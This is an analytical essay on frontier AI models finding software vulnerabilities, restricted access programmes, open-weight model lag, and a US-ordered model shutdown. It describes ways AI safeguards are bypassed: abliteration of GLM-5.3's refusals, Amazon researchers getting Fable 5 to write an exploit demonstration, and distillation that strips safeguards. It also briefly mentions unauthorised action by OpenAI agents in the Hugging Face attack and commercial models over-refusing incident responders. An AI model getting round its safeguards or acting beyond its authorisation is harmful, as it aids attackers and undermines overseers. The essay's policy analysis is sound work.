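ENISA has used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Clubic's French report, *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, describes the most serious, which was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking security flaws. The program did not check whether somebody had already used an account recovery link, so an attacker with an old link could potentially reset the password and take over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

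Four flaws are very few compared with the companies' totals, but outsiders can look up these four and see the repairs. Clubic reports that ENISA had to approach OpenAI for months before it got access.

In November, ENISA published a larger review with CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions. They examined 27 software projects with several frontier models, including some accessed through Daybreak. According to OpenAI's summary, the software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them, which works out to 84. If those 88 were a random sample of everything the models flagged, the share of genuine flaws overall would probably be between 89% and 98%.

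The findings sent to maintainers may not have been a random sample. An agency that wants to keep a maintainer's goodwill will send its most convincing findings first, and people may have discarded the poor ones beforehand. OpenAI's summary omits how many potential flaws the models flagged, how serious the confirmed ones were and how many the maintainers have fixed. The figure is still valuable because the people who judged the findings knew the code. It supports the claim that maintainers can take such reports seriously, at least when experts have helped prepare them.

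Other maintainers have had a much worse experience. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* relays an example from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, in which a frontier model flagged 30 vulnerabilities but only four were legitimate. The rest were redundant, relied on outdated training data or would have broken something that worked.

Better models and the choice of software may each account for part of the gap between 13% (four out of 30) and 95%. But the work people do on a model's findings before reporting them to the maintainer probably matters at least as much. CERT Polska's researchers eliminated false conclusions themselves, which MikroTik's engineers would otherwise have had to do.

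### From found to fixed

By June, the roughly 50 original Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. In the post that repeated this total, Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws had been confirmed or fixed. In many cases only the partners would know, because much of the code belongs to them.

Anthropic has published more about its search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives figures from June, about two months after Glasswing began, for a scan of more than 1,000 projects.

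| Stage | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by the model | 23,019 | 100% |
| Estimated to be high or critical | 6,202 | 27% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 7% |
| Patched | 97 | 0.4% |

Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws the model had found, and maintainers had patched about 6% of those reported to them. The rows are not necessarily subsets of one another, because Anthropic may have reported some less serious flaws.

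The table has no row for confirmed flaws because the published descriptions differ. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, written a few weeks earlier, reports that more than 1,500 of the 6,202 severe findings had been confirmed as legitimate. It isn't clear how far these overlap with the 1,596 that Anthropic's disclosure page listed as reported. Anthropic expected the confirmed number to rise as high as 3,900, which would still leave more than a third of the apparently severe findings unconfirmed.

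The count of 97 is an early one, because maintainers had received many of the reports only weeks before and a careful fix to widely used code takes time. A count from the end of the year would be a much better measure of whether the programme works. The June figures do show where the delay was, and Anthropic wrote that month that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

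The delay also creates a risk. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, and anyone with a comparable model could find many of the same flaws without stealing the list.

### Why the total doesn't measure security

Suppose Ferry, the hospital image server, uses a free software library to read X-ray files, and four other companies use the same library in their own products. If all five scan their code, they may each report the library's one serious flaw. A programme that adds up its members' reports would count five flaws, though one repair would fix all five. Anthropic did not say in its June post whether it had removed such duplicates from the 10,000.

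Some findings are real mistakes in the code but don't help an attacker. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that supports open-source software for cloud computing, gives the example of a program that only an administrator with full control of the machine can run. If the program lets that administrator do something powerful, he gains no power he didn't already have. A model without information about how people use the program may still report this as a vulnerability.

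Severity ratings don't fully solve the problem. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists inflated severity scores among the known faults of AI tools. The right score also depends on where the software runs, so the Ferry flaw might deserve a high score on an internet-facing server and a low one on a machine that accepts files from a single X-ray scanner in the same room.

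A working exploit is stronger evidence that a flaw is dangerous than reproducing the flaw is, but GPT-6 Cyber built one for only about 55% of the Linux kernel flaws it reproduced. Some of the rest may be harmless, and others may just have been too difficult for the model to exploit. Reproducing or exploiting a flaw also does not fix it.

Evidence about real attacks is also mixed. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities can let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine. But attackers had used only 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities by July, according to research by the security company VulnCheck, reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

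The 1% figure has several possible explanations. Repairs may have arrived in time, but attackers need only a few useful flaws and may already have had enough. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and a flaw that AI found in June had hardly had time to be exploited by July. The figure covers flaws found with any AI tool, so even if timely repairs explain it, it can't be credited to the restricted programmes.

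Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check new code before they release it. This is some of the most useful work, but it does not add to the count of recorded flaws. If the model catches a missing length check on the day a programmer makes the mistake, no customer runs the faulty version and no public database records the flaw.

### Firefox after a year of scanning

Mozilla's work on Firefox is a better sign of progress than a running total of bugs found, because its engineers have repeatedly searched much the same code. Early on, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine in twenty minutes, according to the Atlantic Council. Mozilla has since used successive Claude models. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told an Anthropic audience that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

 

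If fewer bugs remain as the searches continue, developers are probably fixing them faster than they introduce new ones. But Grinstead, whose team works closely with Anthropic, also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, so Firefox evidently still contained flaws that the earlier model had missed. The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found are further evidence of this.

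A stronger model may find vulnerabilities in a browser that an earlier model missed, so Mozilla can't scan Firefox once and consider it safe. It needs access to each stronger model before attackers have an equivalent, and engineers to act on the results. Mozilla employs such engineers, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

### The load on maintainers

One example of how the burden has changed is curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs in a vast number of products. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended payments for bug reports in January 2026 because of a flood of worthless AI-generated reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The number of reports then rose, and a larger share proved genuine than in 2024, before AI reports became a problem, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

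Stenberg welcomed the better reports but expected them to make the overload worse. Maintainers can close a report once they find it is false, but if it is true they have to write and test a fix, release a new version and tell users why they should install it.

CNCF estimates that each low-quality report can take hours or days to evaluate. If each of Anthropic's 1,596 reports took one working day to assess, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to assess them all. The average for each of the 281 projects would be between five and six days. A volunteer with four spare hours a week would need about eleven weeks to assess one project's share, before writing any patches. At the same rate, assessing all 23,019 findings would take one person about a century.

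Tired volunteer maintainers are a security problem because they are more likely to let harmful changes into a project. Techzine reports that Christopher Robinson, the Open Source Security Foundation's chief technology officer, warned about attackers who submit such changes while fake accounts post comments in support.

OpenAI runs a scheme with the security company Trail of Bits and open-source maintainers to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes it as a response to large numbers of AI-generated fixes, most of them useless. In June, Anthropic was discussing with outside groups how to review and patch open-source flaws on a larger scale. The European Commission has announced that ENISA will run a campaign to secure critical open-source software.

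OpenAI has also built tools to confirm and fix flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, Defense Factory traces a reported flaw through the code and drafts a repair. Another tool, Red Team (separate from the Daybreak Red tier), confirms flaws and checks whether a patch blocks the exploit. Engineers still have to review and test each patch before adopting it.

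People who report flaws can also reduce maintainers' work. The OpenSSF guide urges them to send a proposed patch as well as a demonstration of the flaw, so that maintainers don't have to start from a description.

These measures make reports easier to handle and patches quicker to write, but they do less to relieve the shortage of experienced people who can tell whether a patch will break something else. Stenberg was concerned about projects that get a bigger backlog but no more maintainers. The Atlantic Council argues that efforts to find and disclose flaws will probably fail if they ignore a project's ability to respond. That seems right, and suggests that paying for maintainers' time would often do more good than running another scan.

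### Patches that nobody has installed

Companies can take months to install a patch even after it is ready. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If such a company ran the hospital's image server, the engineer could find the Ferry flaw in a day and the maintainers could fix it in a week, but the hospital could still be vulnerable three months later.

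The number of patches is likely to grow. Markovic reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled in 2026. The organisations that ENISA consulted in July expected more frequent patching to disrupt services more often, and worried about old products whose makers no longer issue patches. The only remedy for a newly discovered flaw in such a product may be to disconnect or replace the machine.

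ENISA expects that some providers of critical services may have to let software install patches automatically, because human approval takes too long. But automatic updates can cause failures, so a hospital might reasonably accept them for its office computers but not for the server that surgeons use during operations.

### What nobody has measured

How much restricted access has helped defenders depends on what they could have done without it. CNCF wrote in April that many commercially available models could already find vulnerabilities with simple prompts. CERT Polska used a specialised model and a general one, but its announcement does not separate their contributions.

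The closest thing to a comparison comes from an unnamed security firm that Anthropic cites. One in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. If this is accurate, it is a real advantage, since an attacker may need only one missed flaw. But at least one other model found each of the remaining bugs. Outsiders cannot judge how much weight the claim deserves without knowing the firm's name, the number of bugs and the restrictions on the other models.

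Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a proper trial comparing what defenders achieve with restricted and public models. Such a trial would give two equally skilled teams the same code, time and budget, with one team using a restricted model and the other a public one. Maintainers would judge the teams' reports without knowing which team had sent them, and some months later the researchers would count how many of the reported flaws had been fixed.

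There is also no measured fall in successful attacks. Repairs should prevent some, because exploiting software flaws was still the main way into EU institutions in 2025, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. But ENISA kept its rating of the overall threat at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026. That rating leaves out the effect of AI and does not cover the months in which most of these repairs would have reached users.

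A fall in attacks would be hard to detect because a prevented attack leaves no record, and an intruder who finds one flaw fixed may use another flaw or a stolen password. Researchers could compare how often attackers exploit products that defenders have scanned repeatedly with how often they exploit similar unscanned products. Some of the data may soon exist because EU rules have required manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

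## Does restricting access hinder attackers more than defenders?

OpenAI's safeguards stop a thief who asks GPT-6 Astra for a Ferry exploit, and they also stop a hospital engineer who hasn't joined Daybreak. Restriction makes sense only if it costs attackers more than it costs defenders. The usual argument that it does relies on a head start and has three premises:

1. For some time, attackers have no tool as good as the restricted model.
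2. Defenders use that time to find and fix flaws.
3. The fixes reach users before the time runs out.

If the first premise is false, restricting access mostly burdens defenders. If only the second or third is false, it delays attacks but doesn't prevent them.

### How long do attackers have to wait?

Open-weight models give the best public measure of how long restricting access delays attackers, because attackers can download these models and nobody can revoke their access. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

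AISI's first test used 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind. The second test used The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks.

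In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months. The true lag in July may have been a little shorter than AISI's estimate, since the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. But the estimate can't show how long open models would need to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models behind April's big jump in ability, because no open model in the July tests had done so.

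Several later tests bear on that question. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). For the same model, Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified. In November the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks, according to *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Mediafax's Romanian account of a WIRED report.

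| Test and tester | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: ran arbitrary code on 0 of 41 flaws | Leading models: 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps on average | Leading US models: 28.5 steps |
| ExploitBench, Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 50 working exploits in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 in 410 |
| ExploitBench score, Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
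| Simulated company networks, Vals | DeepSeek: 73% of objectives | GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access: 81% |

The gap between 50 and 56 could easily be due to chance. On this one test, an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, though by then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which was well ahead of both. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September had a model roughly as good at writing V8 exploits as the one Glasswing's partners had in April.

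Estimates of the lag still vary. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many cyber tests. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January at four months, so hacking skill may be spreading a little more slowly than other skills, though this compares one model with an average over several.

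The lag may be longer for complete attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen closed models start to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, released eight months earlier. In a separate test of finding software flaws, memorised code helped GLM-5.3 in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, so such tests can exaggerate how well a model would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

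AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a further rapid advance in closed models since April. If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September, open models would match it between January and April 2027. These dates are an extrapolation, and AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change.

### When a weaker tool is good enough

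The first premise is about whether attackers have an equally capable tool, but many attacks don't need one. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if given initial access. The limits on Astra therefore do little to protect a hospital with such a network, but they do much more to protect an up-to-date browser, which weaker models are much less likely to break.

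An attacker can also make up for using a weaker model by running more attempts. In Vals' tests, an attempt cost about $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Sol. The difference in skill was larger on the harder network, where the model had to go through one company to reach another. There Sol completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek completed 21.

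An open model's refusals barely slow an attacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks Irregular gave it. When an open model does refuse, users can alter the model. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by changing its weights, a technique called abliteration, and the model kept most of its normal performance.

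### Copying a restricted model

A developer can also shorten the wait through distillation, in which it sends another company's model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says that illicit distillation of Claude is happening on an industrial scale and can reproduce abilities without Claude's safeguards, according to Help Net Security.

Access restrictions should make hacking skill harder than most other skills to copy through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A public model that rarely writes exploits provides few to train on, and only customers vetted by the developer can use the unrestricted version. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation. It could navigate a simulated network but never built a complete V8 exploit, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. But only a month after Kimi K3 appeared, Z.ai announced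 GLM-5.3, which did far better at exploits, so whatever limited Kimi K3 did not hold Z.ai back for long.

Anthropic has tried to make copying harder. It says the techniques now in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. A hypothetical distiller who had been collecting ten million answers would still get between 100,000 and a million, which may still be plenty for learning a narrow skill. Anthropic also prevents API users from editing Claude's earlier context, which distillers do to extract its reasoning.

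### What attackers have done so far

Attackers use AI, but the public cases seldom show whether tighter limits on access would have stopped them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists several cases, including the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. It also refers to reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. A state that can run its own models doesn't depend on access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

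Criminals may not need the best models either. The Vanguard USA has reported that attackers used AI to attempt mass exploits of old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Restricting AI's ability to find new flaws doesn't protect websites that still have old ones.

Booz Allen also counts the Hugging Face attack, but that was unauthorised action by OpenAI's own agents, not misuse. The consultancy more usefully warns that testers understate the risk if they examine a model without the tools and software an attacker would connect to it. A lag measured between models tested without these additions could therefore overstate how far behind a well-equipped attacker is. Booz Allen concludes that the United States should accelerate both AI defence and AI offence, which would suit a company selling such services.

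### What early access changed

Researchers use the term differential access for giving defenders a powerful tool before attackers can get it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures the effects in Project Glasswing by comparing 13 large American organisations that received Mythos Preview early with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

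So the second premise holds for these companies, which employ some of the best-funded security teams in the world. It is less certain how much of the increase came from restricted access. According to a summary of the study reproduced by Mediafax, the gain was about 120% relative to the Chinese firms but only about 40% relative to 26 large firms from other countries. Those 26 firms could use the public American models, so the 40% may be closer to what Mythos Preview added. It could also be too low, because Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations in April, and some of them may be in the comparison group. Mosk also notes that Anthropic chose the companies that received access and that Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

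The study found that before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk sees this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws attackers had not yet found. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If firms disclose 120% more flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share falls by 55% even though no attacks have been prevented. Most of the reported fall could therefore come from the increase in disclosures.

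A real reduction would also have been hard to detect. The summary gives a starting rate of 29 disclosures per firm each month, or about 380 for all 13 firms. At 1.4%, that is about five exploited flaws a month, and a fall from five to four could easily be chance.

In the first months of Glasswing, the number of exploited flaws did not rise even though many more were published. This eases the worry among critics of disclosure that every published flaw gives attackers a new opportunity. Mosk could observe when vendors issued fixes but not when users installed them, so his study does not test the third premise.

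### How many weeks of protection?

The number of weeks of protection equals the defenders' lead over attackers minus the time needed to find a flaw, write a patch and install it. In the illustration below, the lead is six months and all the other figures are invented. The industrial controller in the illustration runs machinery that its operator stops for maintenance only once a year.

| | Browser | Industrial controller |
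|---|---|---|
| Lead over attackers | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Finding the flaw | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Writing and testing the patch | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Installing it | 2 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Protection | 18 weeks | None: the patch is 46 weeks late |

With AISI's shortest lag, four months (about 17 weeks), the browser's users would still get nine weeks of protection. The controller's users would get none unless the lag was longer than 72 weeks, and all the published estimates are much shorter than that.

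The calculation underestimates the controller's exposure because it assumes that attackers need the restricted model until the lead ends. They need it only to find the flaw. In the illustration, the manufacturer publishes its patch in week 20, and an attacker can then compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The controller may be exposed from that week until its operator installs the patch, a period that could last a year.

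Restricting Astra and Mythos can't stop attackers from using other models, which can now build exploits cheaply. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model chained them into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention. The model's work would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

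Defenders who join late also get a shorter lead over attackers. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview by April, but a hospital might have been able to apply only in October, about six months later. It would receive a newer Mythos than those partners started with, but by then anyone who wanted to attack the hospital could already use GLM-5.3.

Operators of equipment that is slow to patch can still use the time to protect it in other ways. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. If the operator in the illustration took four weeks after learning of the flaw to disconnect the controller from outside networks, it would gain 14 weeks of protection. This requires the manufacturer to tell its customers about the flaw before the patch is ready, without also revealing it to attackers.

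### Defenders who are left out

The best-documented complaint comes from Hugging Face. After the July attack, its staff wanted an AI model to read the logs, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the commercial models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, and says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

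Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quoted the company as saying that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards blocked the company's own work.

The same complaint continued after Daybreak Blue was created. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without guardrails. Blue still refuses nearly all of the advanced work.

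The researchers have a point, but they can download the same open models as the attackers, as Hugging Face did. When a restricted model refuses to help them, they still have the attacker's tool, but they lack the advantage that approved defenders have. That matters because, even with equal tools, an attacker needs only one usable flaw in the hospital's network, while the engineer has to deal with all of them.

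Open models also have advantages for defenders. AISI notes that an organisation can run one privately, without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw it. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, argues that low prices help companies that want to test their own systems. A small firm with a small budget might reasonably choose DeepSeek even if Daybreak accepted the firm.

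O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, considers restriction a practical response but worries about independent maintainers. Large companies can afford access and the legal work that comes with it, but the open-source projects they depend on often can't, even though the maintainers still have to deal with the vulnerabilities that other people's tools find.

Mosk's study partly counters this objection. Independent researchers who earn bounties had no access to Mythos Preview, and they faced new competition from the security teams at the 13 organisations. A researcher who had worked only on those organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some firms outside Glasswing therefore received more attention from skilled researchers. Small maintainers who can't afford bounties probably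 benefited less.

Restricting access can also affect competition. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 13, according to Mediafax's summary. A rival bank might fairly ask why its customers deserved less protection. The answer that somebody had to come first becomes less convincing the longer that bank waits for access.

### Countries outside the programmes

India had to prepare for Mythos Preview before its own agencies could use it. The Indian Express reported that the finance minister met officials in April to discuss the danger to banks and told the banks to take precautions. In June, CERT-In was still a candidate for access, which it has since received.

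Companies in China and Russia are excluded altogether. Mosk warns that restricted release creates a difference in software security between countries, and people outside the excluded countries suffer from it too. Lenovo, for example, could not use Mythos Preview, and a European hospital may well run its office on Lenovo computers. Chinese firms can search their products for vulnerabilities with Chinese models, but those models were weaker during the period Mosk studied.

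Anthropic would have a serious objection to giving Chinese companies access to the model. A model that finds flaws in a Chinese company's products can also find them in American ones, and Anthropic could not easily check what the company or its government did with the results. But someone who already has access could search the Chinese company's products and report the flaws, as CERT Polska did with MikroTik's routers.

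### How the developers reply

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to these complaints mainly by widening access in stages. Axios reported that OpenAI launched the two Daybreak tiers in response to high refusal rates. OpenAI now also lets companies such as IBM and Cisco build its models into services for their customers. Anthropic points to fewer blocks in Fable 5.2, its larger verification programme and the use of Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security.

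OpenAI also does some of the work itself. One of its researchers said the company devotes a significant amount of its computing power to finding and fixing flaws in open-source software for free. Its search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million. This free work answers O'Shei better than a cheaper subscription would, because the maintainers need no access. It still adds to their backlog unless OpenAI also helps them review the patches.

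Free scanning covers only the projects OpenAI chooses, and it will choose those with the most users. OpenAI is unlikely to search the script that one hospital wrote to connect Ferry to its billing system. The hospital's own engineer has to do that, and wider access would give her the tool she needs.

### Is an intelligence agency a defender?

The Financial Times report of Anthropic's work with the US National Security Agency (NSA) on offensive operations raises the question of what the company means by a defender. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites the newspaper's figure of half a dozen Anthropic staff embedded in the agency. One source told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

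The report relies on unnamed sources. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the NSA first used the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began to explore offensive uses. It was unclear whether the agency had used Mythos in a live operation.

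An NSA analyst who finds a flaw in a Microsoft product has done the same work as the hospital engineer who finds one in Ferry. If the analyst reports the flaw, Microsoft can fix it for everyone, but if the agency keeps it for an attack, everyone who uses the product remains vulnerable, including American hospitals. The analyst is a defender only in the first case, yet an identity check would produce the same result in both.

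A supporter of the arrangement could define defenders by whom they protect rather than what they do. By that definition, an agency that breaks into a hostile state's network to learn about a planned attack is defending its own country. Tom's Hardware reports a similar rationale, that America's adversaries will surely use such tools too. The argument is respectable, but Chinese and Iranian agencies could make the same one. It also differs from Anthropic's public case for Glasswing, which was about finding and fixing flaws in the world's most important software.

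Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous drones, and the Pentagon responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk. Those two limits don't cover breaking into foreign networks, so the reported work with the NSA doesn't necessarily violate either.

If the report is accurate, it weakens the head-start argument for people outside the United States. Glasswing was supposed to keep Mythos Preview from attackers while defenders made repairs. A Chinese company would instead face an agency that had Mythos for offence, while Anthropic's terms barred the company from using it for defence. This would give foreign governments a strong reason to develop or download models that no American company controls, which would shorten defenders' head start.

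### Is it marketing?

Independent tests are one way to check whether a developer is exaggerating its model's danger to promote it. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* relays an Ars Technica report that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to the public, had matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. It adds that the risks could still be real, since several leading models may have been reaching the same level.

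Mythos Preview did stand out at writing exploits. Mosk cites CAISI's ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The independent evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually dangerous in one important respect, but not the impression that no other company had anything similar.

Anthropic's spending is also ambiguous evidence of its motives. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The donations cost Anthropic their full amount, but the credits cost it less than their face value and encourage the world's largest technology companies to rely on its product. Publicity alone would not have required this much money, though a company interested only in safety might have given more of it to maintainers.

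Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill. That might be enough time to fix one browser flaw. The warning brought Z.ai the same kind of attention Anthropic received, and Z.ai then released the weights. Anthropic gave up considerably more by keeping Mythos Preview off the general market, which makes its restriction harder to explain as marketing alone.

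OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Z.ai for customers, so their warnings deserve the same scrutiny. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* responds that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests, citing Kimi K3's failure to build a single full exploit. Anthropic's later results for GLM-5.3 support Brockman's view.

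### Wider release or tighter limits?

The best argument for wider release is that attackers already have tools good enough to exploit known flaws and break into weak networks, so withholding help with these problems from ordinary defenders protects almost nobody. Most of the organisations at risk are not in Daybreak or Anthropic's programme, and they have no time to apply once an attack has begun.

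The strongest argument for tighter limits is that a developer can correct a needless refusal later but can't take back a zero-day exploit. Restricted models' lead over open models is also largest where such an exploit would do the most damage, against hardened systems that open models can rarely break. Each additional account slightly raises the risk that somebody will misuse or copy the model while that lead lasts.

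These arguments concern different kinds of work, so a developer can accept much of both. Hugging Face wanted to understand an attack that had already happened. An attacker learns little from a model's explanation of commands he wrote himself, so there is a strong case for letting ordinary users do this kind of analysis. A new exploit chain for a current browser gives an attacker something he doesn't have, and delaying attackers there justifies a good deal of inconvenience to honest researchers. The hospital engineer's harmless proof that Ferry can be exploited falls between these two cases.

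Releasing model weights is a separate question because the developer can't reverse it. AISI accepts that open models bring real benefits but warns that releasing a highly cyber-capable one creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. A hosted model with looser safeguards would give defenders much of the same help, and its developer could still monitor its use and close accounts.

Restrictions meant to give defenders a head start should also expire. Once attackers can download a model that builds a certain kind of exploit, a developer that refuses to build it for a hospital no longer slows them down much. OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's less careful release. It could use this clause to end outdated restrictions and give excluded defenders a date by which they can expect better tools. To do so, it would have to test open models regularly and publish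 which of its restrictions they had made pointless.

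## Who decides: the developer or the government?

OpenAI and Anthropic have made most of these choices themselves. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic and cut off two of its models for 18 days.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

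At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, it had done so by midnight. American hospitals using Fable therefore lost access too, although older Claude models stayed available.

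The two sides described the danger very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The statement does not mention a request to fix anything.

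Anthropic's later tests support its view of the severity. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but Amazon or the government could easily check them. The tests don't show whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request, or whether a more determined user could have used the same method to get something worse from Fable.

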